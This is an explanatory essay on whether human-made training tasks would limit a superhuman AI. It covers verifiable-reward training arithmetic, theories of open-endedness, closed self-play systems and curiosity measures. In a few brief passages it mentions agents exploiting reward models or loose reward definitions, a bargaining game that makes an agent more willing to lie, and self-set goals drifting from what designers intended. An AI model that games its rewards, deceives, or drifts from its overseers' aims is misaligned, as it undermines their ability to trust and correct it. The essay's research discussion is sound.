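# Do human-designed tasks limit an AI that exceeds human intelligence, and what would self-directed learning need?

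## The argument that human tasks would run out

Self-directed learning is training in which an AI system sets its own tasks instead of using ones that people have prepared. A task is a problem with a way of scoring attempts at it, such as an equation and its answer, a programming exercise and its tests, or a board game and the rule for who wins. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned much of their skill in mathematics and programming from tasks that people chose and made checkable. Nobody knows whether such tasks could keep improving a system more intelligent than the people who set them. Some researchers doubt it, and investors have put more than a billion dollars into a company founded on a similar doubt.

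Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the claim most directly in *Absolute Zero*. They write that in a hypothetical future where AI surpasses human intelligence, tasks provided by people "may offer limited learning potential for a superintelligent system", and they give this as a reason for their research. The same sentence is in the abstract that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published later in 2025. The introduction adds that depending only on human-designed tasks may limit how far AI systems can learn on their own. None of the experiments tests either statement. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small even for 2025, to write programming exercises and solve them. The results are relevant to a more ordinary concern in the same abstract, that people cannot write good problems fast enough.

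### What people supply today

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. After this stage, called pre-training, they can improve the model's problem-solving in two main ways.

One training method is imitation. Experts or a stronger model write out a problem, a line of reasoning and an answer, and training makes the learner more likely to produce that response. Zhao and colleagues point out that this method has limits, because the best model in the world has no stronger model to copy and the supply of expert hours is limited.

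The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't need the written-out reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score, called the reward. Here the model receives a problem and produces several attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A verifier, which is a program or procedure that checks answers, marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the word choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Because only the answer counts, the model can arrive at methods that nobody demonstrated.

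People still supply the problem and the verifier, and decide which problems are worth the computing time. In *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, ease of checking helped determine what the model practised. Its developers gathered about 17,000 mathematics problems from the web and competition sites. Because a program can easily misread an answer such as (a + √b)/c, they had a language model reword such problems to ask for a + b + c, a whole number that a simple rule can check. Every problem in the finished set has a whole number for its answer, which excludes questions that call for a proof, a design or a theory.

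### The wider view that human input is a ceiling

Zhao and colleagues' doubts are about the questions humans set. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a better-known argument about human answers and judgement. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

They argue that imitating people makes a system competent at many things, but that in mathematics, coding and science, the human text that could still improve a strong system is nearly used up, and it doesn't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Artificial data from a fixed procedure helps only until the learner outgrows it, so the source of data has to improve as the learner does. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs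 by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

The argument applies to human judgement as well as human-designed tasks. In much of today's training, an expert rates what a system proposes before anyone has tried it out. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling", because a system cannot learn a better strategy if the rater fails to see that it is better. They prefer rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for a new material, with users guiding how the system selects and combines the measurements. They argue that a system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and that only interaction with the world could have corrected it.

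Silver and Sutton's essay reports no experiments. Its point about judgement is persuasive where people do the rating, but it does not carry over well to training with verifiers, because a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not it looks familiar. The proposed replacement also leaves people in the role that Zhao and colleagues doubt, since somebody still has to set the goal, such as a stronger material. A reader could therefore accept everything Silver and Sutton say about human data and still expect human tasks to be good enough.

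Silver has since left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose stated mission is to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first big investment) to date, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, put in $20 million alongside Sequoia, Nvidia, Google and others. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia partners Huang and Lin describe a system that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. That is much more radical than *Absolute Zero*, whose models were pre-trained before they wrote their first exercise. But as Kahn notes, the person training a model with reinforcement learning sets the reward, so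 human choice would still play some part.

The money shows little beyond investors' confidence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, expect language models to improve a great deal more. People who think human input limits AI also disagree about what should replace it. Sutton has cofounded his own company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his cofounder now call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator. That objection seems to apply to exercises that a model writes for itself, too.

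### How a task stops teaching

Human tasks can run out only if a task can stop teaching. Under the most common recipe for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it can, and a little arithmetic is enough to see why. The recipe, group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

normalized score = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

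A positive score makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct attempt scores about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so training pushes the model strongly towards the correct attempt and only slightly away from each wrong one. If seven are correct, the one failure scores about −2.65 and each success about +0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

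How often this happens depends on the success rate p, the share of a model's attempts at a task that are correct. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that eight attempts are all correct or all incorrect as p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | All eight wrong | All eight correct | Mixed, so the task teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.92% | about 0% | 0.08% |
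| 1% | 92.3% | about 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | about 0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | about 0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 99% | about 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

A proof in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. The learning signal from a problem is roughly the variance of its rewards. When answers are marked only right or wrong, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so it is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails or always succeeds.

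Groups without a signal are common. When Ellison and colleagues trained small models on randomly drawn problems, only 37% to 53% of groups contained both right and wrong answers, and the computation spent on the other groups taught the models nothing. The share without a signal tends to grow during training, according to *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), as models start getting every answer right on easy problems while still getting every answer wrong on hard ones. The *DAPO* developers saw the number of problems with only right answers keep rising in their runs. They began replacing groups without a signal, and their model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50.

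Returns also diminish across a whole set of tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours measuring how performance grows with computing effort while the model and the training problems stay the same. The success rate R on held-out problems of the same kind followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

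R₀ is the starting success rate, C the computing effort, C_mid the effort at which half the total gain has been reached, B the steepness, and A the level at which the curve flattens out. A depends on more than the problems. With the same problems, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher A. A plateau on human tasks is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that nothing more can be learned from them.

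### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. A task teaches only if the learner sometimes fails at it and sometimes succeeds.
2. People can supply only tasks within human reach.
3. So a system whose abilities lie beyond that reach runs out of tasks that teach.

The claim that a model needs both failures and successes on a task to learn from it is well supported when answers are marked right or wrong in small groups. Zhao and colleagues built it into their system, which gives no credit for writing a task that the model always or never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also supports it, but reports that tasks that are much too hard can make a model worse. The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts and trained on each class separately. Medium problems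 brought the largest gains, easy ones smaller but steady gains, and hard ones the least. Training on the easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. When the researchers trained on a single hard problem at a time, some runs helped, but many left the model worse. The rare correct answers were often flukes or shortcuts. On one geometry problem, the model gave the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the verifier rewarded it.

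Much of this comes from the scoring scheme, and a different scheme would move the boundary. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that hard problems are bound to yield no signal when every problem gets the same number of attempts. Giving hard problems more attempts recovers some of the signal, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a model needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Imitation needs no earlier success, provided someone has a solution to show. On easy problems, the signal vanishes only because "correct" is the top mark. If the task is to write the fastest program or design the strongest alloy, eight good attempts will still differ in score. A person can set a task like that without being good at it.

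The second step depends on what "within human reach" means. If it means tasks that people can solve, the step is false. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and nobody could prove it until this November, when Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge did so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). If it means tasks that people can state and check, the step is true almost by definition, but the conclusion then applies only to a system that already succeeds at every such task. That system would be far more capable than one that is only more intelligent than people. A system might also use up the tasks in one field while plenty remained in another.

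The argument can be repaired by basing it on gaps in difficulty between problems. A very capable learner might find nearly all human problems trivial and the famous open ones hopeless, with little in between. People may be bad at judging which intermediate problems to write, because they can solve neither those nor the open ones. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but it is consistent with the arithmetic and gives a reason to let the learner look for its own next problem.

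"Limit" also has several meanings in this debate. It can mean that there are too few tasks because good problems cost too much to write. That complaint has nothing to do with superintelligence, and generating similar problems automatically would answer it. It can mean that the tasks are too easy, so that every answer in every group is correct, which is the case the three steps describe. Or it can mean that the tasks are the wrong kind. They may be plentiful and hard enough, but still chosen because people find them interesting or can mark them by machine, like the problems with whole-number answers. No premise about difficulty covers this last complaint. Answering it would mean letting something other than people choose the tasks, which would give the designers less control over what the system learns to pursue.

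Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the argument. The training studies above test whether a learner needs both failures and successes on a task to learn from it. They use the success rate, which measures how hard a task is now, but a learner that sets its own tasks would also need to find out whether it is still improving. Theory can show whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and under what conditions any supply of tasks keeps teaching. Games test whether tasks must run out because people made them, since programs surpassed the best human players under rules that people wrote. Experiments in which language models write their own exercises mostly address the shortage of tasks, because the models have been too small to show what happens beyond human ability. Removing the verifier, or running such training for a long time, tests whether self-made tasks can replace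 human ones. The record of AI on open problems is the most direct test of what people can supply. Drift, a gradual departure of a system's objectives or conduct from what its designers intended, is a possible risk of acting on the conclusion and does not test any of the premises.

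## Theory: the conditions for learning without human tasks

An AI can stop learning from tasks of any source, including those it sets itself. It could, for example, write the same easy exercise over and over. Several researchers have tried to work out what a source of tasks would need to keep a system learning, and whether a system cut off from people and the world could meet those requirements. They rely mostly on definitions, thought experiments and a few theorems.

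### New and learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if its products stay both new and learnable to an observer, meaning whoever or whatever judges the system from outside. The products could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. Later work has built on this definition and disputed it.

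The observer sees the products one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let t be the number of products it has seen, T the position in the series of the product it is trying to predict, and ℓ(t, T) the size of its error. E[…] is the average over any randomness in the system. The products are new if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and learnable if

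for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In the condition for newness, t is the same on both sides, so the observer's knowledge does not change. For any product, some later one is harder for that observer to predict. In the condition for learnability, T is the same on both sides and the history grows from t to t′. Seeing more of the series always improves the prediction of a given product.

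Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research lab whose papers a student at another lab reads in order. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and today's particle physics harder still, so the work is new. If reading the earlier papers helps the student anticipate the next one, it is also learnable. Some invented numbers show the pattern. Suppose the student's error equals the distance between the last paper read and the paper to be predicted:

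| Papers read | Error on paper 31 | Error on paper 40 | Error on paper 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 11 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 20 |

The errors grow from left to right, which shows newness, and shrink from top to bottom, which shows learnability. Random static on a television fails the newness test because, once an observer has learned that it is random, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static.

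Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. To a mouse the designs are new, but the mouse can't learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them perfectly and may find nothing new. The observer's memory also matters. A person who reads Wikipedia in a well-chosen order will keep finding new and learnable articles until they start to forget the earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will struggle with an article on the chain rule. A system can therefore be open-ended for a month or a century and then stop being so.

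Zhao and colleagues imagine that a superintelligent system given human tasks would be in the alien's position. But the alien has little to learn from the designs because it already knows aerospace. An equally intelligent alien that had never seen an aircraft would have a lot to learn from them, and so might a superintelligent system given unfamiliar human tasks.

The definition can count a series as open-ended even though an observer has less and less left to learn from it. Suppose an observer who has seen t products predicts product T with an error of 1/t − 1/T. Both conditions hold, because the error rises with T and falls as t grows. But for an observer who has seen ten products, the error is 0.05 on product 20 and 0.09 on product 100, and it never reaches 0.1. Hughes and colleagues call their learnability condition strict, and suggest requiring only that the error be unlikely to rise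 as the observer sees more products.

### Fixed data and self-observation

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset. Because the model learned the patterns in the data, such an observer can learn them too and then predict the model's output, apart from random variation. The paper's definition of open-endedness averages out that variation, so the output eventually stops being new to the observer. The model can still seem open-ended to people if it covers a broad enough range of subjects, because no person can remember all of it.

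They argue that nobody could efficiently collect, in advance, a dataset that teaches a model to make discoveries, because people seldom record neatly how ideas and inventions develop. They do not rule out that such a dataset could exist. They also suggest that developers could retrain a model on new data, including data from its interactions with the world, or that a model could recombine ideas in the text it is working on if something outside it checks the results. Developers now do both routinely, for instance in reinforcement learning with verifiers, so the argument applies to pure imitation and has little bearing on current training. It also assumes a remarkably capable observer, since only someone who could write a strong model's proofs could predict them.

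Hughes and colleagues say that nothing in the definition prevents a system from being its own observer. A system could produce a series in which each item surprises it, given the earlier ones, but the earlier ones still help it predict the next. Their example is AlphaGo, which played against itself during training. Its search found moves to which its current policy (its rule for choosing moves) gave a low probability, and training built those moves into the next policy. A person who has one "Eureka moment" after another, each building on the last, does something similar.

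When a system uses such observations to improve itself, Hughes and colleagues call the observer a proxy observer, because it is no longer outside the system. Its approval then counts for less, since the system might find its own work endlessly new and learnable while people saw only obscure variations. A system with a larger memory than ours could also go on finding its work learnable after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues suggest, but leave as an open question, that all "reasonable" observers might eventually agree if they all predict in roughly the way of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity. No computer can run this method exactly, so observers would not reach such agreement soon in any case.

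### From superhuman to open-ended

The paper's title makes the stronger claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. The argument is that people and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A superhuman system can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it must be capable of open-ended invention too.

An AI can be superhuman at a task after it has stopped learning. A frozen copy of the finished AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but produces no new policies. Hughes and colleagues apply the term "open-ended" only to the series of policies that appeared during training.

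The inference from superintelligence to open-endedness is safer if the tasks include long research projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence purely by performance, as a system that would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The definition doesn't mention open-endedness, but a system that met it would have some, because ten years of expert research normally includes discoveries that nobody could have predicted at the start. The definition doesn't guarantee that such discoveries would continue forever.

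A system that must keep making discoveries does not have to set its own tasks. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, whose designers gave it a single task, winning at Go, under rules that people had written. They say that the rules made the search manageable, and that people can learn from the results largely because people invented the game. If their argument works, it shows that a superhuman system must keep making discoveries, but it gives no reason to think that human tasks would prevent this.

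Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, supply a better test of whether a human task must run out. They object that a system can produce new and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything, and propose a definition based on reward. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy reward. For each level of average reward ρ, they ask how much a learner would have to know to reach it:

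B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose average reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is the mutual information between those facts and the chosen action, which measures how much the choice reflects them. An environment is open-ended if some learner can keep reaching rewards for which the required information grows in proportion to time. Most familiar bandit problems are not open-ended. With 1,000 possible actions, for example, identifying the best one takes at most about 10 bits of information, so useful learning has to end.

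Zhu and Van Roy prove that one simple problem is open-ended and give an algorithm that keeps learning in it. The learner faces an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, changes the reward by a fixed, unknown amount drawn from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner may turn on any finite number of switches and sees only the noisy total. Most switches lower the reward, but about one in six raises it, so there is always another good one to find. The problem stays open-ended when the only feedback is success or failure, though each further gain in the success rate is then smaller.

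A person can write that task down in a few lines, so a fixed human task does not have to run out of things to learn. But the example is weaker than it looks because the switches are independent. The learner gains an ever longer list of facts about switches, which would not make it better at anything else.

Genewein and colleagues use an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, as a guide to what general intelligence means. The agent with the highest possible score cannot run on any computer. Real systems can only get closer to it, so they would never exhaust this very broad set of tasks. They might exhaust the much smaller set that people would think of, care about or be able to check.

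### Schaul's closed system

Tom Schaul, who was one of Hughes's co-authors, asks how far a system could get with no outside contact at all. In a closed system, nothing enters or leaves after the start. Inside is an agent that learns. Outside is an observer who measures its performance but cannot send the result back in. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that such an agent can master any desired ability if three conditions hold:

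- Feedback. The agent needs a signal that is informative enough to learn from and that agrees with what the observer wants. The observer's own judgement cannot get in, so the signal has to come from a proxy inside, such as a reward function. An agent can correct its behaviour in the light of feedback, but it cannot correct the feedback.
- Coverage. The agent's own actions determine what data it sees, so it has to keep exploring everything the observer cares about. Perfect feedback is no help with a good strategy that the agent never tries.
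- Scale. The agent needs enough memory and computing power. Schaul points to the record of reinforcement learning, in which fairly simple methods solved hard problems once they had enough of both.

Schaul calls these conditions necessary in the body of the paper but presents them as sufficient in the abstract. Schaul argues informally for sufficiency, reasoning that an agent with enough practice on the right things and a correct score should improve, and that past successes suggest it does.

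The main example is a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection C of theorems and conjectures, and a collection L of lemmas (smaller results used in larger proofs), which starts out empty. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new proof of a statement in C that the checker accepts. It may also make up statements and add them to L. Over time it might learn to break theorems into parts and to write lemmas that it can use again and again, and so prove more of C. The observer only checks whether a proof of the hypothesis has appeared. (The actual proof this November did not come from a closed system.)

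Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a checker can verify proofs. The agent could still collect rewards by proving one easy theorem in slightly different ways, unless somebody defines "new proof" carefully. People also have to choose the statements in C. The agent adds the intermediate statements between those and the ones it can already prove.

Those lemmas save time, but the argument doesn't take time into account. A program that learned nothing could write out every possible string of symbols and give each to the checker, and it would eventually find a proof if one existed. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just 50 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. We therefore learn very little from the claim that a closed system could prove the hypothesis "in principle". The interesting claim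 is that self-made lemmas would shorten the search enough to matter. That depends on efficiency, which Schaul deliberately sets aside on the grounds that limits on computing may be temporary.

### Language games and the meta-critic

Outside mathematics, feedback is much harder to provide. Schaul argues that none of the ways of training language models in 2024 would work for a closed system. Predicting the next word keeps a model close to real text, but it poorly matches what users want and cannot take the model beyond its data. Human ratings match what people want, but they come from outside the system. A reward model trained to imitate such ratings can be part of the system, but the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes.

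Schaul's proposed remedy is a large collection of language games, a term borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Schaul defines a language game as a set of rules, which can be written as code, under which one or more players exchange text and each receives a numerical score at the end. Debate, negotiation and role-play can all take this form. Playing a game generates data, and scoring it provides feedback. Schaul admits that this is almost true by definition, since any interaction with a usable score counts as a language game.

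This approach depends on having many games. It is very hard to write one score that captures everything an observer wants from a conversation, but a reliable score for a narrow game is feasible, and many different games together can cover a wide range of skills. Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for thousands of years, and doubts that any single game would keep them from getting stuck.

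A meta-critic, as Schaul calls it, must then decide which games to play. It keeps the games that do more good than harm overall, rather than grading individual answers. It can wait to decide until the agent has played a game for a while, and judging a game by its results is easier than designing a perfect one. For example, a bargaining game might make an agent better at reading the other side's interests but also more willing to lie. The meta-critic could then drop the game, even if every score in it was correct.

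However, the same difficulty applies to the meta-critic, which is also inside the system and is therefore another proxy. Schaul suggests guiding it with a sample of the tasks that the observer cares about, if one is available. This would reintroduce human tasks, but for testing instead of training. That may be worthwhile because a test set can be far smaller than a training set, but it has the weakness that Zhao and colleagues point to. If people cannot write tasks hard enough to teach a superintelligent system, they may not be able to write tests hard enough to distinguish between two such systems.

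Cao and Yang (2026) raise a related problem in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. Some of the most valuable discoveries are new concepts, such as entropy or the gene, whose worth became clear only through theories and technologies that the concepts themselves made possible. An evaluator built around today's problems would miss most of that value. Cao and Yang propose two conditions for a useful new concept. It must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and it must make it possible to solve at least some problems that were too hard to solve with the same amount of search. A meta-critic could apply this test to problems it already has but not to problems that nobody can yet express, so it might discard a game just before the game became useful.

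Schaul also considers letting the agent choose its own games and write new ones. The agent would then fully set its own tasks, but it would no longer have a well-defined score for how well it sets them. Schaul leaves open whether learning progress, the measured change in ability over time, could serve as that score. The extra freedom also increases the risk that the agent will depart from what its designers intended.

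### What thinking alone can add

There is an old objection to any scheme of this kind, which is that a system talking to itself cannot learn anything it didn't already know. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, state it exactly. Let X be what a model is trying to learn and Pₜ the model after t rounds of training on its own output. If neither the generation of data nor the training uses anything about X beyond what the model already contains, then

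I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I is again mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is an application of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem. Suppose X is how a coin has landed in a locked room. A model that starts with no information about the coin will still have none after a million rounds of reasoning about coins. One look through the keyhole would give it the full bit.

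Wang and colleagues note that the assumption no longer holds when a model receives outside data or its outputs are checked against the truth. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that a fixed verifier is enough, provided it is independent of the model's current state. It also describes a model trained to judge conversations by criteria it had to infer itself. The model's judgements got worse even though the conversations stayed the same, because its criteria had drifted. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a game's rules and ending conditions give self-play a stable external structure, even if the program generates nearly all of the play.

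"Closed" therefore has two meanings in this literature. Schaul's system for the Riemann hypothesis is closed in the sense that nothing enters it after the start, but not in the sense of the inequality, because it contains a proof checker that the agent cannot change. The same is true of *Absolute Zero*, where a code interpreter runs the programs.

The inequality is also weaker than it looks in mathematics. A reasoner with unlimited time would have no uncertainty about whether a given proof is valid, because validity follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, so it rules out nothing. A learner with limited time may still be very uncertain and have a great deal to discover. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned from no human games. A short program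 can state the rules of Go and the training method, so traditional information theory would suggest that AlphaZero learned almost nothing from them, yet it became far better than any human player.

### Learnable information

Finzi and colleagues respond with a measure of information that takes the learner's limits into account. Consider every program P that could model some data X within a fixed amount of computing time, and choose the one that minimises

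length of P + E[log 1/P(X)]

The second term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program. The length of the best program is the learnable information, called epiplexity. The remainder is what still looks random to a learner with that much time. A string that repeats 01 forever has little of either. Pure noise has almost no learnable information and a large remainder. Pictures of animals have a lot of learnable information, because a good model of them has to capture many connected patterns.

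On this measure, computation alone can create something to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules decide which cells on a grid live or die at each step. A learner with unlimited time could work out every future step from the rules, but one with less time does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, which are not described in the rules. Go strategies emerge from the rules of Go in much the same way.

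In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models that write, solve and check their own tasks. They argue that such a system keeps improving only if each round of tasks contains more learnable information than the last. Tasks that are too simple contain little learnable information, and tasks that are too hard look like noise. They derive three requirements from this argument.

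One proposed condition is asymmetric co-evolution. Writing a task and checking its solution must be easier than solving it, so that a model can train itself to do something it cannot yet do. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. As the solver improves, the proposer that writes tasks and the verifier that checks solutions must also gain its new skill, or the tasks become too easy. The model's size and thinking time should also increase, because a model with both fixed can absorb only so much structure. Finally, the system must seek outside information, such as documents, chosen to address what the solver currently gets wrong. Otherwise it keeps reworking what its weights already contain.

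Liu and colleagues support this with two small experiments on the kinds of programming exercise used in *Absolute Zero*. In the first, they compared tasks written by three language models and found that the stronger models wrote tasks with more learnable information. Exercises that asked for a program that fits example inputs and outputs contained much more of it than exercises that asked for a missing input or output. In the second, a model kept training on its own tasks. The learnable information fluctuated instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems narrowed to a few patterns.

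These results fit the theory but don't establish it. No experiment varied learnable information alone, so they can't show that a lack of it caused the decline. The measured information also rose and then fell as the solver got larger, which fits poorly with the requirement that capacity grow. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to larger models memorising the data instead of finding patterns. They also acknowledge that some learnable structure doesn't help with any task, so the measure can't replace ordinary tests of ability.

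The three requirements and Schaul's conditions are best read as reasoned design advice. A single system that kept improving without one of them would show that that one was unnecessary. By contrast, the inequality that Wang and colleagues use holds for every system that meets its assumptions, so no experiment could overturn it. Proofs of this kind can establish that some knowledge is out of reach or, as with the endless row of switches, that some task never runs out. None of the arguments establishes how fast a real system would improve or how long a real proxy would stay accurate.

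The concept of learnable information is also a reason to doubt that human tasks would run out as soon as a system surpassed people. A task that looks like noise to one learner can contain structure that a more capable one can learn. As a system improves, it stops learning from easy tasks but starts learning from some that were previously too hard. People can supply many such tasks, including unsolved problems and data that nobody has explained.

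### The world outside

Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed base their objection to synthetic data on a "big world hypothesis". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the view that in many problems the learner is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The world also grows more complex as simulators do, presumably because the new computers and everything people do with them are part of it, so bigger computers would not close the gap. Any model of the world is therefore only an approximation. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of a 2026 interview, Sutton and Javed conclude that a system has to keep updating its approximations from experience.

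This is a serious problem for a model that writes its own exercises about the physical world. If it has the wrong idea of how a metal bends, it can write many exercises and grade its answers by the same mistaken idea, so more practice would make its answers more consistent without making them more correct.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a rival view, the "platonic representation hypothesis", that large models trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality. If that is right, a good enough learned simulator might prepare a system for the real world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) takes a middle position. It proposes that for a simulator to pose the same challenge as a big world, a larger learner should always do better in it, without diminishing returns, and the best learner of any finite size should never stop learning. A closed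 system with such a simulator would always have more to learn, but it would be learning facts about the simulator, and only some of them might be true outside it.

The objection has much less force in mathematics, programming and games. A proof checker doesn't simulate mathematics, and the rules of Go are all there is to Go, so there is no larger reality for the system to get wrong. What a closed system can find out depends on what settles the question:

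| Question | What settles it | Can a closed system find out? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best move in this Go position? | The rules of Go | Yes, with enough computation |
| Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | The axioms and the rules of logic | Yes, if a proof exists and the search reaches it |
| Do two results in its training data contradict each other? | The two texts | Yes |
| How strong is this new alloy? | A test of the metal | Only as far as the physics it already has allows a prediction |
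| How did the coin land in the locked room? | The coin | No |
| What do people want from the system today? | The people | Only as far as old records still hold |

A closed system can work out the consequences of its existing information, and these may be enormous, but it cannot learn new facts about the world. Learning those facts requires feedback from the world, but humans need not set the tasks. That feedback can come whether a person asks for a stronger alloy or a system with laboratory instruments chooses its own experiments. A closed system also cannot find out that its designers have changed their minds, because people are part of the world too.

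## How a learner could measure its own progress

A learner that sets its own tasks needs a score that separates useful practice from wasted effort. Schaul left open whether learning progress could be that score. Researchers began building such scores into machines around 1990, calling the idea artificial curiosity, so most of them come from work on simulated agents and small robots. Some measure how badly the learner predicts, while others measure how quickly it improves, how far its performance falls short of the best possible, or how often it succeeds. Several of these scores can stay high even when the learner is learning nothing.

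### Prediction error and the noisy television

The oldest measure is prediction error. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes systems from 1990 that earned more reward the worse they predicted what they would sense next. The hope was that a predictor would improve wherever it was still wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a later version:

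reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the image the agent sees at time t, and aₜ is its action. The function φ turns the next image into a shorter list of numbers, and f is the agent's prediction of that list. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual list.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone, without game scores, in 54 simulated environments. The agents collected more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a pattern that the agent has rarely seen, so an agent looking for surprises also scores points. Burda and colleagues partly credit game designers, who arrange games so that a player who seeks out new things also advances. The measure may therefore have worked partly because people designed the environments.

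Rewarding a learner for its prediction errors fails when something stays unpredictable however long the learner studies it. The standard example is a television that shows random noise. The learner can never predict the next picture, so its reward never falls and it has no reason to stop watching.

Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, where an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the far room. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found the room. Agents that also earned a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

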